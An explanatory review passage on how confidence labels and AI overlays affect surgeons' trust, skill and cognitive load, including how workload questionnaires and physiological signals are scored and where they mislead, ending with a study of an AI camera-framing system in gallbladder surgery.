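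Lower trust in the worst outline did not lead to significantly better drawings. Hudson and colleagues scored each drawing against a reference outline with the Dice score:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times \text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside one} + \text{area inside the other}}$$

A perfect match has a Dice score of 1. For an imperfect match, Dice gives a higher number than the overlap score the Keio researchers used for their gallbladder overlay, so their 0.70 for the alert zone would be a Dice score of about 0.82. Clinicians drew the sella more accurately with the AI, but the two groups did not differ significantly on either the best or the worst outline.

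When the AI was inaccurate, the enhanced group's scores were more consistent. The middle half spanned 0.07, compared with 0.21 in the basic group (p = 0.004). Fewer clinicians therefore strayed far from the typical drawing, which is encouraging for safety. However, this measure leaves out the worst quarter of drawings, which are the most likely to lead to injury.

### Calibration or undertrust on the final clip

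Trust also stayed lower in the enhanced group on the final clip. This lower trust was well calibrated if the final outline was poor, but if the outline was good, it was undertrust, which could lead a surgeon to ignore correct help.

Since the final clip interrupted the decline, its outline must have been more accurate than the previous one. The clinicians seem to have noticed, because median trust rose by about two-thirds of a point in both groups. If the final outline was as good as the first, trust should have returned to about 5.00, so both groups undertrusted it, the enhanced group more so. If it was mediocre, the enhanced group's 3.67 may have been about right and the other group's 4.33 too high. We can't tell which is true without knowing the AI's accuracy on that clip.

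Clinicians may have trusted the improved outline too little. The enhanced interface made trust fall further when the outlines got worse, but it did not make trust rise further when the outline improved, and a label that tracks reliability should do both. After seeing several poor outlines, each with a warning, clinicians may have carried their doubts into the last clip. The result for the worst clip is therefore better evidence of calibration. A future experiment could test this by ending on an outline as accurate as the first, so that any difference in trust between the two would measure the doubt carried over.

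### What a confidence label measures

A confidence label is useful only if it is low when the outline is likely to be wrong. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system computes this label during live pituitary surgery. The model estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to the sella. The system averages these probabilities over the region it has classed as sella, repeats this 24 times a second, smooths the result and shows it beside the outline, for example as "Sella: 92%". The surgeon turns the outline and label on and off with foot pedals.

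Averaging confidence across the whole outlined area can hide low confidence at the edge. Suppose the model gives 98% to the middle nine-tenths of the area and 55% to the rim. The label would read about 94%, even though the surgeon has to decide how far to open the bone at the boundary, and the model's predictions there are close to guesses.

The label shows the model's confidence, which may not match its accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the pixels it identifies as sella with 90% confidence really are sella. If the model is overconfident, a surgeon whose trust exactly matches the label will be overconfident too. Khan and colleagues therefore intend the score to indicate confidence, not to measure accuracy directly.

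The study enrolled eight patients, and the system ran in six operations after a start-up fault prevented its use in the other two. In the first of the six, the model wrongly marked sella over a carotid artery. The three surgeons and one nurse who used the system gave it a median trust score of 4.3 out of 7. This moderate score seems reasonable for an early system, but with so few users and no separate ratings for good and bad outlines, it is only weak evidence about calibration.

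Surgeons want to know the model's confidence. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons the same still frame with five different additions to the overlay and asked them to rate each one from 1 to 5.

| Addition | What it shows | Mean rating | A common objection |
|---|---|---|---|
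| Certainty map | Where the model is more or less sure, in colour | 4.18 | It clutters the view |
| Certainty score | One percentage for each structure | 4.08 | Nobody knows what percentage is safe |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the scene matches the training images | 3.80 | One number for the whole scene is too general |
| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training images | 3.68 | There is too much to look at |
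| Saliency map | The parts of the image that mattered most to the model | 3.62 | It does not show whether the model is sure |

When the surgeons ranked all five against a plain overlay, they did not place saliency maps or nearest neighbours significantly above it. Saliency maps are the most common explanation in research on medical images, so developers may be putting most of their effort into a display that surgeons have little use for. Surgeons thought numbers were more practical during an operation and maps were better for teaching.

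The comments show that percentages can be hard to interpret. One surgeon asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" Another expected to accept a score of 80 if the other structures were in the 60s but reject it if they were in the 90s, so that surgeon's reliance would depend on the neighbouring labels as well as the outline itself.

These preferences are for mock-ups that the researchers drew by hand and filled with made-up but plausible values, and nobody had to make a surgical decision with them. Surgeons nevertheless rated the certainty score 4.38 for showing how accurate the prediction was, the highest rating for any display on any question. Apparently, surgeons can take a percentage as a measure of accuracy even when no model has computed it.

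### Where labels and explanations go wrong

The effect of a label depends partly on whether people already trust the system too much or too little. In *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (2024), 23 endoscopists judged whether 60 polyps were benign or premalignant, first alone and then with an AI prediction. Their accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6%. Endoscopists initially disagreed with the AI in 501 cases and switched to its answer in 183 of them (36.5%).

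The researchers classed 244 of those 501 decisions (48.7%) as appropriate, because the endoscopist had either followed a correct prediction or disregarded a wrong one. Tossing a coin at every disagreement would have scored about 50%, yet the researchers describe appropriate trust as common. If every endoscopist judged every growth and changed their mind only after a disagreement, the figures imply that they followed roughly 40% of the correct predictions and 29% of the wrong ones, so most of their mistakes came from rejecting correct predictions.

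Some of the predictions came with a confidence score, which made endoscopists less willing to follow the AI unless the score was above 60. These endoscopists were already too sceptical, so a label that made them more cautious was unlikely to help much. The threshold is also hard to interpret because the score ran from 0 for a benign prediction to 100 for a premalignant one, so a high score may have persuaded endoscopists because they feared missing a cancer.

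High confidence scores can instead make clinicians trust an AI system too much. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI system that was 81% accurate. High scores raised the clinicians' trust, but also led them to over-rely on the system and made their diagnoses less accurate. Low scores reduced trust and slowed them down. Confidence labels are supposed to raise and lower trust in this way when the scores are informative, but this does harm when the model is confident and wrong.

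Explanations are supposed to let people check the reasoning behind an output. If a saliency map shows that the model relied on a metal instrument rather than the bone, the surgeon has reason to reject the outline. But a map centred on the bone looks sensible whether the outline correctly stops at the edge of the sella or wrongly extends over the artery. An explanation that looks equally good in both cases can change how much surgeons trust the outlines overall, but it can't help them distinguish right outlines from wrong ones.

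The wider evidence is mixed. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 11 studies out of 57 in which clinicians' trust matched what the AI could do. In one, explanations helped clinicians agree with correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But three of the 11 linked clinicians' behaviour to over-reliance or related biases, particularly when an explanation seemed highly reassuring or time was short, both of which could easily happen in an operation.

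In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines on spinal scans. When they could see the model's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their time per scan fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. But the trust average combines accurate and inaccurate outlines. The pituitary experiment is more informative because it reports trust separately for the AI's best and worst outlines.

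### Experience with the anatomy

Experienced surgeons should find it easier to spot errors in an AI outline, but they also have less to gain from an accurate one. Work on pituitary overlays began with a small study of still images, *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-four people at one London hospital outlined the sella on six images, first alone and then with an AI outline laid over their own. Their mean Dice score rose from 70.7% alone to 77.5% with the AI outline.

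| Group (six people each) | Dice alone | Dice with AI | Outlines changed, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.2% | 78.9% | 25 |
| Junior trainees | 72.1% | 80.1% | 25 |
| Intermediate trainees | 71.6% | 76.3% | 12 |
| Experts | 73.4% | 74.5% | 14 |

With the AI, students outscored the experts. Outlines also covered less area outside the sella. Covering too much is the more dangerous error because a surgeon could mistake an artery for a safe place to enter. But everyone made a second attempt immediately after the first, so some of the gain may have come from looking again. The researchers had also picked clear frames, with little blood or blur.

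Experts used the AI less than students did, but not clearly with better judgment. Experts' scores improved on 13 of 36 images and worsened on six, while students' improved on 24 and worsened on eight. (These counts do not fully match the number of outlines changed, which is lower in both groups.) Experts made fewer changes for the worse mainly because they made fewer changes overall. Khan and colleagues suggest that experts either had little room to improve or trusted the AI less, but the study did not show which.

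Williams, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Surgical Scene Recognition*, found the opposite pattern. They asked neurosurgeons, anaesthetists and operating room nurses whether 15 frames from brain operations showed an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. One survey collected 230 responses without AI. Nine months later, a second collected 118 responses from people who also saw the AI's answer, a map of the image areas it was based on and a statement that the system was 81% accurate. Overall accuracy was 70% in the first survey and 78% in the second. Senior neurosurgeons showed the largest difference, with 77% accuracy without AI and 92% with it. Nurses scored 65% without AI and 70% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

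The AI was right on 13 of the 15 frames and missed an aneurysm on the other two, so the 12 senior neurosurgeons who saw its answers faced 24 wrong ones in total. They correctly identified 79 of 84 views containing an aneurysm, so they must have overruled the AI in at least 19 of those 24 cases (79%). Surgeons in the gallbladder experiment did far worse, rejecting only 39.4% of wrong overlays. The neurosurgeons also rejected nine of the AI's 96 correct answers on frames without an aneurysm.

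The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. One of the two missed aneurysms was in clear view, and 85% of neurosurgeons had spotted it without help. A boundary that is a few millimetres out is much harder to see, even for an expert. The aneurysm survey also gave people information about the system's reliability, which the 2024 pituitary study did not, and different people answered its two rounds. The second round included only 12 senior neurosurgeons, too few to show that experts in general benefit most.

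Other results mostly fit the pituitary pattern. In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, trainees performed better with AI in simulated operations, while experts' performance stayed high and stable. Certified surgeons' lower recognition of injuries in *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* may have been due to chance, but the paper suggests that an overlay might disrupt how experts usually search the image.

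Confidence labels might help experts use good outlines. When the AI performed best, senior clinicians in Hudson and colleagues' experiment had a median Dice score of 0.95 with the enhanced interface and 0.90 with the basic one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066), but it is consistent with experts discarding good outlines because they can't tell how reliable the outlines are.

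### Trust after errors, and skill after long use

A surgeon who uses an overlay every week will see it fail, and their trust depends partly on when the first failure comes and what follows it. There is little direct evidence from surgery. For AI systems in general, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reports conflicting findings on whether early or late errors damage trust more. The answer depends on the stakes, the severity of the error and what users expected. Trust can recover if the system then performs well. People may also stop noticing errors that are repeated.

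Showing an AI's uncertainty may reduce the effect of its past errors on trust. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, pharmacists used AI to check whether bottles contained the right pills. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their trust in each trial depended less on their trust in the previous one. If surgeons respond the same way, confidence labels should help trust recover as well as fall. This is slight evidence against the idea that doubt carried over from earlier clips explains the low trust on the final pituitary clip, although checking pills is a very different task.

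Long use of a system may also affect how well people work without it. A surgeon who has lost the habit of searching for a structure is less able to check an overlay and less prepared to continue when it disappears. The evidence on this loss of skill, or deskilling, comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI draws a box around possible growths.

Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the endoscopists' centres introduced it. The share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became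 20% worse*, that the endoscopists may have become used to looking for the AI's box, and compared this to drivers who depend on Google Maps. He was speculating, because the researchers had not expected a fall and had collected no data on its cause. The patients or the season could also have differed between the two periods.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted how often an endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 mm.

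| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced endoscopists find more growths while it was on. Their detection rate seems to have stayed higher afterwards, but three of the seven, all of whom had started with below-average rates, performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Once the analysis accounted for who performed each procedure, almost no lasting gain remained (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no change). The AI therefore did not teach them to find more growths on their own, or measurably reduce their ability to do so.

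For experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio after AI was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end means a fall of about five percentage points, close to the six in Poland, so the Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of that size. It makes a large, general loss less likely, though, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also calls a separate study by Okumura and colleagues reassuring.

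Surgeons may respond differently from endoscopists. An overlay that marks a duct helps with a structure the surgeon must find in every operation, whereas many colonoscopies contain no growth to find. To detect a loss of skill, researchers could ask surgeons to outline the anatomy on unassisted video clips before they start using an overlay and at intervals afterwards, and compare their results with those of colleagues who never use one.

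## Measuring a surgeon's cognitive load

Researchers cannot observe a surgeon's cognitive load directly, so they estimate it from the surgeon's own reports, performance on an extra task, or signals such as brain activity and pupil size. Agarwal, Ang and Wong (2026) concluded in *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* that no existing method is at once continuous, non-invasive, sensitive, specific and realistic enough for the operating room.

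### NASA-TLX and SURG-TLX

The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which came out of research on aircraft crews in the 1980s. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* defines workload as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance, so two surgeons can operate equally well under very different workloads. The questionnaire has six subscales, usually rated from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Some people probably misread the performance subscale, because it runs from "good" to "poor" and a high rating means the person thinks they did badly.

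The Surgery Task Load Index (SURG-TLX) keeps the three kinds of demand but replaces performance, effort and frustration with task complexity, situational stress and distractions. In *Development and validation of a surgical workload measure*, Wilson, Poolton and colleagues (2011) tested it on 30 novices who practised moving objects between pegs with keyhole instruments, then repeated the exercise under different kinds of stress, such as time pressure, physical fatigue or a distraction. Their ratings rose on the matching subscales, although being evaluated did not make them significantly more anxious. The subscales can therefore help identify the source of a burden, at least for beginners doing a simple exercise.

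Scoring has two steps. First, the surgeon chooses the subscale in each of the 15 pairs that contributed more to the workload. A subscale's weight is the number of times the surgeon chose it, from 0 to 5, so the six weights add up to 15. The surgeon then rates each subscale, usually from 0 to 20. The table shows invented answers for one operation.

| Subscale | What the surgeon rates | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
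|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demands | How mentally tiring the operation was | 5 | 14 | 70 |
| Task complexity | How complex it was | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Situational stress | How anxious the surgeon felt | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Temporal demands | How rushed the pace was | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Physical demands | How physically tiring it was | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Distractions | How distracting the surroundings were | 0 | 4 | 0 |
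| Sum | | 15 | 54 | 170 |

The highest possible sum is 15 × 20 = 300, so the weighted total on a scale of 0 to 100 is:

$$\text{weighted total} = 100 \times \frac{\sum (\text{weight} \times \text{rating})}{15 \times 20} = 100 \times \frac{170}{300} \approx 56.7$$

Many researchers skip the pairs and average the ratings, which gives the "raw" or unweighted total:

$$\text{unweighted total} = 100 \times \frac{\sum \text{rating}}{6 \times 20} = 100 \times \frac{54}{120} = 45$$

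The weights in this example are typical. *Weight watchers* points out that the pairwise comparisons don't let people directly mark two subscales as equally important. Anyone who answers consistently ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so one subscale drops out of the weighted total. That total can therefore miss the effect of an AI that interrupts. If the AI's alerts raise this surgeon's distractions rating from 4 to 16 and the weights stay the same, the unweighted total rises from 45 to 55, but the weighted total doesn't change because distractions has a weight of 0.

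Both totals also cover more than cognitive load. A robot that lets the surgeon sit may lower the physical demands rating, and therefore the total, without reducing the mental effort of the operation. For an overlay, the mental demands rating measures cognitive load more directly than the total does.

### Why totals from different papers are not comparable

Weighting alone can change a NASA-TLX total by more than many interventions do. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) calculated unweighted and weighted totals from the same seven people's ratings of a chart-reading task. The unweighted total was 51.81 and the weighted one 65.29, because people gave more weight to the subscales they had rated highly. Neither version is clearly better. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) found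 29 studies that compared them, and the unweighted total was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) says the unweighted version is now common practice, mainly because it saves time.

Surgical papers also differ in how they measure workload. Haak, Heid and colleagues (2026), in *Automated intracorporeal tool exchange with the Symphera multi-tool prototype*, report weighted SURG-TLX totals from 0 to 100. The protocol *Using Flow Disruptions to Examine System Safety in Robotic-Assisted Surgery* combines six ratings from 1 to 20 and rescales them to 0–100, without mentioning weights. Kennedy-Metz, Wolfe and colleagues (2020), in *Surgery Task Load Index in Cardiac Surgery*, used a modified version with five subscales, one from a different questionnaire.

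Kelkar, Natarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of cognitive workload and surgical outcomes*, report workload totals of 137 for eye operations with a conventional microscope and 113 with a 3D display. They summed the weighted ratings without dividing the result. They give the maximum as 600, but their method allows at most 300 because all six weights cannot be 5 at once. On the usual 0–100 scale, their totals would be about 46 and 38.

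The scale's range matters just as much when a paper reports only a difference in scores. In *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that an AI system that keeps the surgeon's target in the centre of the screen lowered SURG-TLX scores by 1.52, but they do not say on what scale. If that is the average of ratings from 0 to 20, it equals 7.6 points out of 100, but if the scale already ran to 100, the change was tiny.

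NASA-TLX and SURG-TLX totals are not interchangeable. In *Developing a subjective instrument for laparoscopic surgical work*, 25 people rated the same simulated tasks on both, and their NASA-TLX ratings were significantly higher. Averaging the ratings also assumes that the step from 5 to 10 means as much as the step from 15 to 20, and nobody has shown that surgeons use the scale that way. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) criticize the index's arithmetic in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*.

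Researchers can avoid much of the confusion by publishing all six ratings, the weights and the formula, so that others can recalculate the total. They can also compare each surgeon's scores with the same surgeon's other scores. Hart and Staveland found that people disagreed widely about the absolute workload of a task but ranked tasks in much the same order, so a change in one surgeon's score is more informative than a difference between two surgeons' scores.

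### What surgeons remember afterwards

Surgeons can't fill in a questionnaire while they dissect, so they rate the operation from memory. In *A prospective study of surgeons’ workloads and associated factors in real-world practice*, 65 Japanese urologists submitted 2,169 NASA-TLX reports within seven days of surgery. Complications during the operation added about nine points to the score. Some of that increase may reflect hindsight, because a surgeon who knows the operation went wrong may remember it as harder.

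A single rating also hides short peaks. If a surgeon's load is 15 for 55 minutes and 90 for the five minutes around the bile duct, the average is only 21. Kennedy-Metz and colleagues partly solved this by asking heart surgery teams to rate three phases separately, straight after each of 23 operations. While the heart-lung machine was running, surgeons averaged 47.7 and anaesthetists 19.6. Averaged over the whole operation, the scores were 42.6 for surgeons and 35.1 for anaesthetists, and the difference was no longer significant. But a phase can still last an hour, and an overlay may matter for only a few minutes of it.

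### Secondary tasks

A secondary task measures load by testing how much capacity is left over. The surgeon operates and also responds to a simple signal, for example by saying "yes" whenever a small device on the ankle vibrates. Researchers record the reaction time and the share of signals missed, then compare both with the same surgeon's results at rest:

$$\text{slowing} = \text{reaction time while operating} - \text{reaction time at rest}$$

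Suppose a surgeon responds to a signal in 0.4 seconds at rest, 0.6 during routine dissection and 0.9 near the bile duct, where they also miss one signal in five. Compared with rest, responses are 0.2 seconds slower during routine dissection and 0.5 seconds slower near the duct, which suggests that dissection near the duct leaves the surgeon less spare capacity. The method can detect a change in load within seconds, and it doesn't depend on the surgeon's memory or on what they are willing to admit.

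Measuring cognitive load with a secondary task depends on the surgeon putting the operation first. A surgeon who tries hard to answer every signal may score well on the secondary task while operating worse, and one who chooses to ignore the signals will appear overloaded. An overlay mostly adds to what a surgeon has to look at, so responses to a visual signal may reveal the added load when responses to a sound or vibration do not, but the visual signal also draws the surgeon's eyes away from the tissue.

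In a live operation, the extra task is hard to justify because it takes mental capacity from the patient's surgeon. Wilson and colleagues used a second task as one of the ways to put novices under stress. Responding is also difficult because the surgeon's hands are busy, the feet may be on the pedals that control the camera or the cutting current, and spoken answers interfere with talk among the team. Signals also have to be infrequent. One every 30 seconds gives only 12 in a six-minute dissection, so the difference between missing one and missing three could easily be chance.

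Secondary tasks add to the surgeon's load, so they are better suited to simulators. In the operating room, researchers could instead time how long the surgeon takes to answer questions that the team would ask anyway. This adds no load, but researchers don't control when the questions come or how hard they are.

### Signals from the brain, eyes and heart

Sensors can monitor a surgeon throughout an operation without the surgeon having to answer questions. Each records a bodily change that tends to accompany mental effort but also has other causes.

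| Signal | Usual change as load rises | Response time | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta/alpha ratio from electroencephalography (EEG) | Rises | Seconds | Energy devices, eye movements, tense muscles, loose electrodes |
| Pupil size and index of pupillary activity | Rise | About a second for size, longer for the index | Light from the screen and room, gaze angle, blinks |
| Heart-rate variability | Falls | One to five minutes | Talking, physical effort, caffeine, alcohol |
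| Near-infrared spectroscopy | Blood oxygen in the front of the brain rises | Several seconds | Head movement, unrelated changes in blood flow |

EEG records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Theta waves, at 4–8 cycles a second, tend to strengthen at the front of the head when people hold more in mind. Alpha waves, at 8–12 cycles, tend to weaken when they pay closer attention. Gu and colleagues combined the two:

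$$\text{theta/alpha ratio} = \frac{\text{theta power at the front of the head}}{\text{alpha power towards the back}}$$

If theta power is 6 units and alpha power is 3, the theta/alpha ratio is 2. The ratio rises to 2.5 if theta increases to 7.5 or if alpha falls to 2.4, so researchers need to report theta and alpha power separately.

Energy devices cut and seal tissue with high-frequency current, which electrodes and their wires can pick up. Gu and colleagues put shielding in the surgeon's cap, kept only frequencies between 4 and 30 cycles a second and filtered out sudden bursts. They also removed any component that software rated at least 90% likely to come from outside the brain, such as the eyes or muscles. Surgeons often seal vessels when something bleeds, so the recordings may be worst, and most affected by this cleaning, during the most demanding minutes. Some surgeons also find the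 caps distracting or get headaches from them.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 100% for EEG in detecting mental demand. Sensitivity is the share of demanding periods that are detected, so a device that always reported high load would also reach 100%.

Pupils widen with mental effort, usually by less than half a millimetre. Light can change their width by several millimetres, so pupil size is an unreliable measure of load in keyhole surgery, where the surgeon watches a bright screen in a dim room. An overlay that brightens the picture could narrow the pupils and make the surgeon's load appear lower than it is. The index of pupillary activity counts small, abrupt changes in pupil size per second instead of measuring the size itself, so slow changes in brightness affect it less. Flickering overlays, smoke and quick glances between screens could still disturb it.

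Eye trackers also record blinks and where the surgeon looks. Agarwal and colleagues cite a review that linked more frequent blinking to higher load, yet people commonly blink less when they watch something closely. Gaze patterns also depend on the layout of the room. Gu and colleagues suspected that the surgeons' gaze was more scattered with the second monitor simply because there were two screens to look at.

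Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats, and it tends to fall under stress. A common measure, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. Intervals of 800, 840, 810 and 850 milliseconds differ by 40, 30 and 40, which gives an RMSSD of about 37 milliseconds. More even intervals of 700, 710, 705 and 715 milliseconds give about 9. RMSSD needs at least a minute or so of clean data, so it cannot track stress that lasts only ten seconds. Chest straps record the intervals more reliably than watches do. Surgeons also have to talk to their teams, which changes their breathing and therefore their heartbeat.

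Plain heart rate is easier to record but needs a baseline. Kelkar and colleagues clipped a sensor to the surgeon's toe and measured an average of 82.3 beats a minute with the conventional microscope and 79.2 with the 3D display, a statistically significant difference. But the rates already differed by two beats before surgery (69.4 and 67.4), so only about one beat of the three-beat difference arose during the operation.

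Near-infrared spectroscopy shines light through the forehead to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries in the outer part of the brain. Active regions draw more blood, but the change takes several seconds. The sensor tolerates movement better than EEG but cannot reach deeper regions. Blood flow may also change for reasons unrelated to thinking.

### Why the measures disagree

A surgeon working calmly beside an artery may have wide pupils and a high theta/alpha ratio but a normal heartbeat, because the task takes concentration without causing alarm. After an easy finish, the same surgeon may rate the operation's workload as moderate on a questionnaire. These results could all be correct, because the pupils and brain signals follow effort from moment to moment, the heart responds more to stress and exertion, and the questionnaire records an overall impression.

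Agarwal and colleagues describe a comparison of keyhole and robotic surgery in which NASA-TLX showed no difference in fatigue, but heart measurements showed less fatigue with the robot. In another study, surgeons' reports of stress closely matched their heart-rate variability. Agarwal and colleagues also describe research on remote surgery in which a delayed video signal affected surgeons' brain activity before they noticed their performance getting worse.

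Performance cannot show which measure of cognitive load is right, because surgeons who notice that they are tired try harder, so their work may stay equally good while their load rises. An overlay could also help without changing the number of errors, by letting the surgeon reach the same standard with less mental effort.

When measures of cognitive load disagree, researchers can also choose to report the most convenient result. If a study tests ten unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold and the AI has no effect, at least one measure has about a 40% chance of looking significant. Researchers therefore need to name their main measure in advance and match it to the effect they expect. For example, they could use pupil or brain signals to measure load during a brief decision near a duct, and a questionnaire to measure it over a whole operation.

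### Classifying load automatically

Developers want software that combines these signals to recognise overload as it happens. Sharma and Krüger (2025), in *Unraveling the Connection*, plan a system that uses brain, eye, heart and muscle signals during simulated robotic surgery. They suggest a robot could respond to high load by giving more support or adjusting its autonomy.

Current models classify surgeons' cognitive load with modest accuracy, 65% to 79% according to a review by Agarwal and colleagues published in October 2026. This range is hard to judge because they do not report how many load levels the models had to distinguish. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two equally common levels and 33% with three. A model that always predicted "low" would also score well if most recordings came from easy tasks.

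They also do not report whether the models had to classify surgeons who were absent from the training data, which can make a large difference. Developers usually cut each recording into short pieces, and if they divide the pieces at random, the same surgeon appears in both training and testing. The model may then learn that one surgeon has wide pupils and happened to do the hard tasks. A stricter test trains the model on all surgeons but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each surgeon. Until models pass this test, we cannot assume they would be 65–79% accurate for a new user. A short recording of each new surgeon at rest might help, but the test should then include that step too.

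The labels treated as correct are also uncertain. Developers have to label each recording as high or low load, based on either the task's difficulty or a questionnaire. A skilled surgeon may find a difficult task easy, and a questionnaire score covers the whole task, including its quiet minutes.

Even 79% accuracy would be too low for live warnings. Suppose a surgeon is overloaded for nine minutes of a three-hour operation, and the model classifies 79% of both overloaded and normal minutes correctly. It would flag about seven of the nine overloaded minutes, but also about 36 of the 171 normal ones. About five out of six warnings would therefore be false, and these could distract the surgeon they were meant to help.

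### No agreed danger level, and the problem of too little load

Nobody has established a score above which a surgeon becomes unsafe. Kennedy-Metz and colleagues mention a proposed threshold of 50–55 on the questionnaire, above which errors may become more common, but they say it is still under debate, and they did not record errors themselves. A limit of 55 would have classed Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's seven volunteers as safe on the unweighted total but overloaded on the weighted one. The two experienced surgeons in Haak and colleagues' study rated keyhole operations on pigs with ordinary instruments at 72.9 on average. That average comes from four questionnaires, but it suggests that a fixed limit could class routine work as unsafe. Hart thought a useful "redline" was a long way off because ratings are relative.

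A lower cognitive load score does not always mean safer surgery. Agarwal and colleagues link errors to both high and low load, and attribute those at low load to inattention and distraction. This matters most for robots that carry out part of an operation. A surgeon supervising a robot that mills bone may have nothing to do for long stretches, but still has to notice when the cutter strays.

In Kennedy-Metz and colleagues' study of heart surgery, anaesthetists' cognitive load scores fell by 23 points when the heart-lung machine took over from the patient's heart and lungs, then rose by 24 once the patient came off it. A surgeon supervising a robot could face a similar rise, but wouldn't know when to expect it.

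Workload questionnaires may not reliably show whether a surgeon supervising an AI system is likely to miss a fault. Hart notes that people can rate the workload of an apparently undemanding watching task as very high because boredom makes it hard to stay attentive. One supervising surgeon might therefore give a low score because little happened, and another a high score because watching was exhausting, though both were equally likely to miss a fault. SURG-TLX is poorly suited to distinguishing these cases because it omits effort and frustration, the two NASA-TLX subscales that would probably reflect the strain of watching.

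Secondary tasks are more practical when a surgeon is supervising a robot than during hands-on surgery, because a supervising surgeon has capacity to spare. Researchers could show an occasional harmless signal on the robot's display and record how long the surgeon takes to notice it. Slow responses would suggest drifting attention rather than overload. However, the signals give a bored surgeon something to do, so they may prevent some of the lapses they are meant to detect.

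## Whether AI assistance lowers or raises cognitive load

Two studies from 2026 used the same workload questionnaire, SURG-TLX, and got opposite results. In one, surgeons reported a lower workload when software kept the picture centred on the tissue they were about to work on. In the other, surgeons reported a higher workload when software outlined the anatomy. The surgeons who saw the outlines also operated better, so a lower workload score does not necessarily mean a better system.

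### AffordView: framing the picture for the surgeon

In keyhole surgery, an assistant usually holds the camera and has to guess where the surgeon wants to work next, and the surgeon has to say when the guess is wrong. AffordView, which Gu and colleagues developed in Wuhan, does part of this job by adjusting the picture instead of the camera.

The researchers trained AffordView on 423 clips from recordings of gallbladder removals. Software located the instrument tips and tracked how the tissue moved and stretched, then marked on earlier frames the spot where the surgeon went on to work. A model learned to predict that spot. During an operation, AffordView crops the live picture around the predicted spot, enlarges it by up to 1.67 times and shows it on a second monitor beside the ordinary view. In 13 operations in which the surgeon and the assistant both wore eye trackers, the assistant's gaze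 typically trailed the surgeon's by about 0.2 seconds, while the model's predictions had almost no lag.

Gu and colleagues tested AffordView in 12 pairs of gallbladder removals. Five surgeons operated, and 12 beginners held the camera. In each pair, the same surgeon and assistant did one operation with the ordinary view on both monitors and another with AffordView on one monitor. Workload scores on the SURG-TLX were 1.52 points lower on average with AffordView (p = 0.014), mainly because surgeons gave lower ratings for mental and physical demands. Three other measures fell in the two phases for which the researchers had trained the model.

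| Average change with AffordView | Dissection around the cystic duct | Freeing the gallbladder from the liver |
|---|---|---|
| Theta/alpha ratio (brain activity) | −0.40 (p = 0.023) | −0.42 (p = 0.012) |
| Index of pupillary activity | −0.037 (p = 0.021) | −0.040 (p = 0.002) |
| Spoken instructions to the camera assistant | −2.92 (p = 0.002) | −1.83 (p = 0.019) |

The instructions are the easiest of these measures to interpret, because a surgeon who doesn't have to direct the camera has one less task. The brain and pupil measures are harder to translate into effort, but they also suggest lower cognitive load.

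An EEG index of general alertness showed no consistent difference, and neither of two measures of how widely surgeons' gaze wandered fell significantly. Alpha waves at the back of the head weakened while surgeons freed the gallbladder, which Gu and colleagues interpret as a sign of closer visual attention. Surgeons may therefore have watched the tissue at least as closely, with less effort to get it into view.

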